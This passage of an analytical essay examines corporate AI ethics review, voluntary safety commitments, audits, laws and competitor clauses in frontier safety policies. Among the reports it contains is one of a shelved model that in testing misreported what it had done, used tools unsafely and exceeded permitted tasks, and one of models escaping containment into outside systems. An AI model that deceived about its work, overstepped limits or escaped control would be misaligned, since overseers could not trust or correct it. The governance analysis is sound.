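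Ethics staff persuaded product teams by arguing that a regulator might object or that the product had a defect. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because a concern that is neither a legal risk nor a defect gets little attention.

In the hypothetical persuasion study, a company's ethics team could probably have some influence by warning that profiling users might break data protection law, or that customers will dislike a pushy chatbot. It would have much less influence if it objected that cheap, effective persuasion is bad for elections. A university committee working under the Common Rule should not consider that objection, so neither kind of reviewer is likely to press it.

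The broadest account, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 and found progress. In the early studies, developers typically waited for a public incident, or relied on one employee's concern, before testing whether a system treated groups of people differently. Studies since 2023 describe regular testing, specialised jobs and company oversight boards. Some employees' performance targets now include the quality of their documentation, the kind of incentive Metcalf's interviewees had wanted.

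Even so, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. The teams doing it are short of staff and time, and many people burn out. The figure counts papers that mention the problem rather than companies that have it, and researchers who study barriers tend to find them. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but also have an employer in it.

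Deng and colleagues report that startups find it harder than large companies to support ethics work, because they are fighting to survive. This is some evidence that commercial pressure weakens review. But startups also have fewer people and less money, and would probably do less reviewing even if they faced little competition.

According to several of the studies, regulation helps ethics staff win support because executives already take legal risk seriously. A law also binds a company's rivals, so complying need not put the company at a disadvantage. But regulation doesn't guarantee good work. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, which already have laws on privacy or discrimination, companies often formally required fairness tests but rarely provided people who knew how to run them.

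The research provides little evidence of how ethics review affects products. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn why a reviewer felt powerless, but they can't show what a product would have been like without that reviewer, who may have prevented problems despite feeling powerless.

### Google's council, Axon's board and OpenAI's lost team

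Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in March 2019. Its eight members, chosen by the company, were to meet four times that year and give advice, but would have had no power over products. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything. Employees had more influence on Google than the council did, although they had no formal role in the review. The episode doesn't show whether the council's advice would have mattered, and competition had no visible part in it.

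In 2019 the outside ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, recommended against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. An advisory board can change a product if the chief executive listens. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools, which went well beyond the trial the board had reviewed. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

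Pressure from rivals does not seem to have driven the company's decision here either. Its chief executive wanted to respond to a massacre and believed in the technology. The resignations brought publicity that private advice could not, but board members can resign only once, and the company then loses its most independent critics. In December 2025, about six years after Axon agreed to leave face recognition out of its cameras, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that included it.

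OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on how people might control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

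This was a serious loss, but mainly of research, because the team's job was to invent safety methods, not to approve releases. Having such a team does not determine whether a company has a strict review before launch.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it would not. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes this as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

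NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks but more deceptive. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, tried to use outside software tools even when that could be unsafe, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

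It is less clear who made the decision. Researchers flagged the behaviour and Jain explained the outcome, but press coverage attributes the decision to OpenAI as a whole. Jain's team may have had the final word, or it may have advised executives who agreed with it. Those are very different kinds of review, and it is impossible to tell from one successful refusal which kind this was. The test would be a case in which the safety staff said no and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to go ahead.

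This refusal was easier than many others would be, partly because the faults were also product defects. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so the safety staff could make the argument about product quality that Ahlawat and colleagues found so effective. Refusal would be harder if a model did exactly what its users wanted but harmed other people.

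OpenAI was also already under scrutiny. Since July, two of its models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and another had got into an Australian health database. Earlier in September, Anthropic's leaders had urged AI companies to slow down, and Altman had backed them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm is more willing to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. The public calls for a slowdown may have made that expectation a little more reasonable.

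The refusal also had a limited reach, because OpenAI had already built the model when it shelved it. Jain said that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), which suggests a lower bar for models it uses only internally. OpenAI came closer to stopping research the week before the cancellation, when it temporarily halted the training of its top models on tasks that involve external tools.

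Astra is probably not the only AI product that a company has held back. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, while newspapers tend to report failures of review. A list of famous cases will therefore make company review look weaker than it is, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### Ethics washing and ethics suppression

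Critics often accuse companies of ethics washing, or adopting ethical language and review bodies mainly to look responsible. Some insiders agree, including an engineer who told Metcalf and colleagues that the appearance of effort sometimes matters more than results. But the accusation is about motives, which are hard to establish and often mixed. Google, for example, may have wanted both good advice and good publicity from its council. Ali and colleagues found that the term fits only partly, because ethics staff did get products changed, though inconsistently and with a lot of diplomacy.

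*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for formal ethical oversight that has little practical influence on a company's decisions. This can happen even when the company still believes in its principles. Reviewers may have too little time, or no way to take a concern to somebody who can act on it. Ethics suppression is close to erosion, except that the written rules can stay the same while the reviewers lose their influence.

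Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, public statements, journalism and academic work. Frimpong concludes that all four had visible structures for responsible AI, but that these were often advisory and that competition to release products quickly reduced their influence further.

The part about competition does not follow from the evidence. Frimpong deliberately chose companies that faced strong competition and had public controversies over AI governance, so every case has both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. The study also needed companies under little competitive pressure, to see whether their reviewers had more influence. The argument would also be hard to disprove. Frimpong finds less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, yet takes this to show that even mature oversight is at risk.

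Some of Frimpong's evidence predates the commercial race that ChatGPT set off after its release in November 2022. The main evidence on Google is the dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru left in December 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models (Google says she resigned), and Mitchell left in February 2021, so the race cannot explain either departure. Meta's problems with misinformation and content moderation also began before generative AI, as Frimpong acknowledges.

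Frimpong also acknowledges that public documents do not reveal confidential discussions, that the study includes no interviews, and that a single researcher did all the coding. The paper is more useful for the questions it suggests asking about any company, such as whether reviewers can delay a release, whom they report to and how much time they get.

### Other reasons why a team loses influence

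Microsoft laid off its entire ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts that affected less than 5% of its employees. Cost cutting is the simplest explanation other than competition, but it can only explain why Microsoft was cutting jobs, not why this team lost everyone. That choice must reflect a judgement about what the company could do without.

Executives are sometimes right to think that a team's work is poor or that it worries about the wrong things. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Closing a team that works like this could improve a company's review if something better replaces it. When Leike left OpenAI, he said he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities. An outsider can't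 easily tell whether such a dispute is about safety, money or which research is promising.

A company that disbands an ethics or safety team may have moved the work elsewhere. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and OpenAI said that other groups would continue the Superalignment team's work. Such statements can be true, though they are also convenient for the company. Specialists within product teams may hear about problems earlier than a separate department would, but they report to the managers whose launches they might need to delay.

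If competition were the main cause of weaker ethics review, a company would shorten its reviews or grant more exceptions soon after a competitor's launch, but only for the products that compete with it. This pattern would not completely separate competition from cost-cutting, because a company that loses customers to a rival may cut costs in response. But it would be much better evidence than the closure of a team. Companies could provide this evidence without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many projects their reviewers examined, delayed and refused each year, and how often an executive overruled them.

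## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments, and what follows if they do not

Few companies publish how often their reviewers delay or refuse a project, so outsiders mostly have to judge them by what they promised in public. The first major set of promises to a government dates from 2023, when 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised to:

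- test their models for dangerous behaviour
- share information about risks
- guard their models against theft
- reward outsiders who find flaws
- mark AI-made images and sound
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- study harms to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 companies were keeping these promises at the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

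### One indicator, two companies

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on their wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed that it was doing what it had promised, and 0 otherwise. News reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

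The commitment on theft concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. One of the commitment's three indicators is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might leak or steal the weights. Anthropic scored 1 because its frontier safety policy mentions an insider risk programme. OpenAI scored 0, with the note "No evidence found". On another indicator, OpenAI scored 1 and Anthropic scored 0, because only OpenAI had described how it limits staff access to the weights. Both companies therefore scored 67% on weight security.

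The scores show which company had written publicly about an insider programme. If OpenAI had one but described it only to its own staff, it would have scored the same as a company without one.

Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper's tables show 23% because they give Palantir full marks instead of zero. As far as Wang and colleagues know, Palantir does not train frontier models, so it has no such weights to protect. Full marks by default also inflate the highest average, 92% for marking AI-made images and sound, because half the companies do not make models that produce either. Without that commitment, the overall average would be about 47%.

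The indicator closest to ethics review is whether a company gives its trust and safety team enough resources and authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. A committee of OpenAI's directors can delay a model's release, but the company failed because Wang and colleagues found no mention of a trust and safety team.

### Why silence is not proof of a broken promise

Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score zero on them. It may have good reasons not to discuss its security, since describing its defences in detail would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the model weight security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more with little danger.

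Some companies had also promised less than the scores imply. The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. A company that signed that version and never built such a model had promised very little about its models, but Wang and colleagues still scored every company on its flagship model.

The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

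Many of the promises are so vague that careful people disagree about whether a company has kept them. Before discussion, the two scorers gave the same answer only 76% of the time, while random guessing on yes-or-no questions like these would produce agreement about half the time.

The companies also had different amounts of time to act. Apple had only about five months before the cut-off, which partly excuses its 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Two months can hardly explain that gap, since both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. Six of those seven also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices, and they have the six highest scores. The seventh,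 Inflection, scored 37%. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large AI developer with staff who write safety documents.

This makes it hard to tell whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but a company that wants customers would do that anyway. Measuring the effect of the commitments would have required scoring the same companies before they signed, or comparing them with similar companies that did not sign. A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven companies directly what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found progress on testing and on marking AI-made content, and less on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders. Wang and colleagues' own findings largely agree, but both exercises depend on what companies chose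 to reveal.

### The Seoul commitments and a newer set of grades

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made further promises, which 20 eventually signed. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level. They also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this, in time for the next summit in February 2025.

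In this case, not publishing does break the promise, because the companies promised to publish a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies had still not done so by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. The other 12 had kept that part of their commitment, but a published framework can be weak, and a company can ignore it.

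The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies twice a year. For its July 2026 index, seven researchers and governance experts judged nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Anthropic came first with a C+ and no company got an A in any area. The South Korean newspaper article *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

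FLI grades companies against its reviewers' idea of good practice, which may be stricter than anything the companies promised. Mistral, which lets anyone download its models, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing AI. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer FLI's questionnaire, so the reviewers had less information that could earn them credit.

Only four companies appear in both FLI's index and the audit by Wang and colleagues. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take the top three places in both, in a different order, and Meta ranks below them. Two random rankings of four companies would put the same one last a quarter of the time, so this agreement only modestly supports either set of scores. Both also draw heavily on what companies publish, so writing well about safety may raise a company's score. Companies differ widely in both, and even the top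 score is 17 percentage points short of full marks in the audit and well below an A in the index.

According to 민, FLI also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped the red lines at which they had promised to stop development, and it feared that this would push other companies to lower their standards. Wang and colleagues' audit could not have detected such erosion because it describes a single date, but a new audit using the same 30 indicators could.

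Scores give critics something definite to quote. Wang and colleagues cite a study which found that an older index, which rates technology companies on users' rights, gave campaigners clear, newsworthy material. But there is little sign that a bad grade does a company much harm. xAI got an F in July 2026, and in September its chief executive signed a new set of safety commitments at the White House.

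### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Tribune. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested the accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

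Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese company signed either.

The accord has four layers of controls and audits but originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the six companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force.

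| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
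| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board of directors | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Speed is a good argument for the accord. The companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing. The European Union proposed its AI law in 2021 and could not fine the developers of general AI models under it until August 2026.

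Another argument is flexibility. The National Law Review suggests that a general duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. It also argues that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work, and that a board committee gives safety concerns a way to reach directors when a quick launch could make a lot of money. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

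The main objection is that nothing happens to a company that breaks its word. Trump called the AI Responsibility Accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts it with a presidential order from June, also voluntary, for the government to examine frontier models before release.

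The audits also have weaknesses. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the accord sets no standards for an auditor's qualifications or independence. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, there is no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass quite different tests. Publicly traded companies also pay their own financial auditors, but the law regulates those auditors and requires companies to publish the auditors' opinions. The accord sets no deadline for the audits and does not require companies to publish the findings.

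The auditors also judge only whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company designs weak controls, an auditor could truthfully report that they work as intended. Nobody has to ask whether a project is worth its risks, which is the central question in ethics review. The accord would probably not affect the hypothetical persuasion study, because persuasion is not among the dangers it lists.

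Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 commitments that promises should be specific, suited to the companies that make them, and publicly verifiable. The accord does better than those commitments on the first two points. Whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December is a yes-or-no question, and all six signatories develop AI models. But the public will still have to rely on each company's own account of what the auditor found.

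### When a broken promise becomes illegal

A promise can acquire legal force in two main ways. The law can punish a company for misleading people about what it does, or it can require every company of a certain kind to do what some had promised voluntarily. Only the second binds competitors that made no promise.

| Rule | Largest penalty | Does it bind a rival that promised nothing? |
|---|---|---|
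| Federal ban on deceptive business practices | Usually no fine for a first offence, but potentially billions for breaking a later order | No, unless the rival's conduct is itself unfair to consumers |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it trains very large models, with the main duties reserved for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
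| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, if it offers its models in the EU |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, enforces the ban on deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. If the company in the persuasion study had told its users that an outside ethics board approves every experiment on them, and then ran the study without asking the board, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. A competitor that ran the same study but had never mentioned ethics review would not have misled anyone. To stop the competitor, the FTC would have to show that the study was unfair, meaning that it caused substantial harm that users could not reasonably avoid and that was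 not outweighed by the study's benefits.

Penalties for breaking public promises can take years, as they did for Facebook. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

A promise to the White House would be harder to enforce in this way than a promise to customers. Few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer guards model weights, so a company could argue that a false statement about this security misled no customer in a way that mattered. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises, since companies that promise nothing go unpunished, as in Han and colleagues' model of pledges.

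California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, removes some of that incentive. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a lab's framework says it will test each new model for help with biological weapons, and the lab skips the test, the state's attorney general can sue. False statements about following the framework are also illegal. A large competitor that promises nothing breaks the law too, because it must have a framework.

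But the company still writes the framework, and it can weaken its own rules as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public can see the change, but the law does not prevent it. The penalty is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation for the smallest company with the full set of duties, and a smaller share for larger companies. The law covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so it would not apply to the persuasion study.

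New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has much the same design. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The federal government may try to overturn laws like these. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws he considers "onerous". The Commerce Department was supposed to identify such laws for the task force, but by April 2026 it had missed its deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Even before a court rules on a law, a company that expects it to be overturned may put off making expensive changes to comply.

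The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer the most powerful general AI models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, wherever they are based. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to do this. A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and show that it complies by some other means.

Meta refused to sign the European code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to follow the Act. A year later it signed the White House accord, which has no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code but not the accord, so a company that has not signed one agreement may still have accepted other constraints. However, the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the market, so a lab that keeps a model for its own research, or sells it only outside Europe, may avoid much of it.

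These laws bind a company's largest rivals in the same market, but they have less effect on rivals that are too small to be covered or do no business there.

### The FTC's inquiry and the bills in Congress

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that Anthropic expects the inquiry might impose significant costs and force changes to its model design.

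So far these are demands for evidence, not findings that anyone broke the law. If the FTC brings a case based on what a company said about its safeguards, that case would be an important test of whether voluntary safety promises can have legal consequences. A case based on unfairness could matter more to companies that have promised nothing.

The inquiry also has an awkward connection to the accord through the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. He attended the meeting that produced the December deadlines, and Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names him among the leaders of the task force. His involvement could make the promises more credible, since one of the officials who negotiated the dates runs an agency that can investigate false claims about meeting them. It could also make the agency reluctant to embarrass companies that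 are cooperating with the president. The task force's official purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI, which can conflict with slowing a company down.

Congress could bring all frontier labs under federal oversight. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Beyond that, they differ:

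- The FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan, would add no binding federal safety standards to these powers.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

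None of the three would override stronger state laws. All three would apply to companies whether or not they had signed the accord, including Microsoft and Amazon, which stayed out of it in September.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule comes closest to addressing harm to outsiders, because it would make a company pay for some of the damage its models do to other people. Tan's calculations suggest that a large enough penalty of this kind can remove the advantage of deploying first. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 also lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce a new one.

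## Company safety policies that depend on what competitors do

The bills before Congress would bind every large lab at once. Without such a law, each lab must decide how careful to be while its rivals are free to be less careful. Several labs' frontier safety policies address this with a competitor clause, a passage that makes a safeguard depend on what rival labs do. The most elaborate is Anthropic's, which dates from February 2026, when the company gave up an earlier promise to pause unilaterally.

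### From a promise to pause to a recommendation for everyone

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes caused by its models. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. That commitment remained in every version up to 2.2, of May 2025. From October 2024, however, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

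Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November, keeps that structure. Anthropic now lists its own plans next to its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, to run ambitious security research projects, and to test its models' alignment systematically. The standard it recommends for the industry is much harder to meet. A developer should be able to argue strongly that not even its own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe,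 and that no state could do so by stealing them. Anthropic has promised to carry out its own plans but has not promised to reach the level of safety it recommends.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each party would gain if everyone showed restraint but not if it did so alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research.

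Two new duties partly replace the old promise. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. Some of these goals have produced results, including one that Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes. In February, the company set out to become as good at breaking its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it pays to try. It met this goal in October 2026, before the January 2027 deadline, and did not need any rival to act.

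The risk reports expose the company's reasoning to criticism, but critics can't veto its decisions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the first report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether an assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.

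### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy sets out three scenarios in which Anthropic still promises to delay its work. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
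- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that same argument. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- **General upleveling.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

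Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model whose safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry. A rival is about two months from finishing a similar model. The rival has published a short safety policy and a few test results, so Anthropic has only weak evidence about the rival's safeguards.

The first scenario doesn't apply, because two months is soon on any ordinary reading. The second and third don't apply either, because strong evidence is lacking. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay in this case. Under its pre-2026 policy, it would have had to pause unless it invoked the exception for a more reckless rival.

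Changing the details of the case changes the answer:

| Nearest rival | Evidence about the rival's safeguards | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Two months behind | Weak | No delay |
| Two months behind | Strong, and the safeguards are poor | No delay |
| Two months behind | Strong, and the safeguards are good | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| Two years behind | Any | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until the lead has gone |

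Anthropic's promise to delay is firm when the company is far ahead or its rivals are demonstrably careful. It requires nothing in a close race between secretive companies, the situation in which models of AI races predict the most danger. Oddly, a rival that publishes less about its safety work also frees Anthropic from its duty to delay.

The second scenario is less likely to apply when there are more rivals, because the evidence has to cover all of them. If Anthropic had a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each of four rivals, and those chances were independent, it would have a 24% chance of getting such evidence about all four.

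If Anthropic justified going ahead in the invented case partly by arguing that its model added little to the danger already coming from others, it would still have to compare its safeguards with its competitors' in its next risk report, explain how much the comparison had influenced the decision, and describe what it had done to warn the public and press for regulation. If that argument played a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board, would both have to approve the report. This is a real and unusual check, but both bodies would be judging the company's account of its rivals using evidence that is weak by assumption.

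Anthropic also remains free to pause whenever it likes. It made this explicit in version 3.1 after readers found the point unclear, and says it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the appendix (Anthropic, 2026). This freedom is useful if the people in charge want to pause, but it doesn't help an employee or trustee who wants to make them pause.

### How close the invented case is

The first two scenarios depend on what counts as highly capable, and Anthropic has revised that definition twice since February. At first the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The July version requires progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms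 each normally improved 3-fold in a year, the combined gain would be 9-fold, and doubling the rate would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. The company also decided that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

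But the first scenario also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The investors' filing doesn't give the company's expected date for one, so outsiders can't tell whether Appendix A already applies. If it does, its effect depends on how close Anthropic thinks OpenAI and Google are.

Outsiders also lack the evidence behind the decision. METR saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. But METR could not publish the company's forecasts for future models. Anthropic said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, but if every lab adopted the second scenario, each would need strong evidence about the others and would have the same reason to withhold evidence about itself.

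### OpenAI's clause and Google DeepMind's

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

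The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, Fortune (2025) reported. On paper, though, it is stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's requirements stand until a rival releases something dangerous, while Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't begin until it has good evidence about its rivals. If OpenAI were the leading lab in the invented case, it could not use the clause to relax its requirements, because the rival has released nothing, but it might be able to two months later.

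OpenAI's clause also has a weakness in its condition about overall risk. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, OpenAI could argue that relaxing its own rules would add little risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether that was true. The public would at least know that the rules had been relaxed. In its announcement, OpenAI does not commit to the kind of detailed comparison with competitors that Anthropic requires of itself, or to getting a second body's approval.

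Google DeepMind was vaguer in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, on the grounds that they would do society little good unless other developers used them too, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them. The wording does not specify exactly when the company could decline to adopt a safeguard. A rival's failure to adopt it could be enough, even if the rival had released nothing, and the clause itself does not require the company to disclose when it has relied on it.

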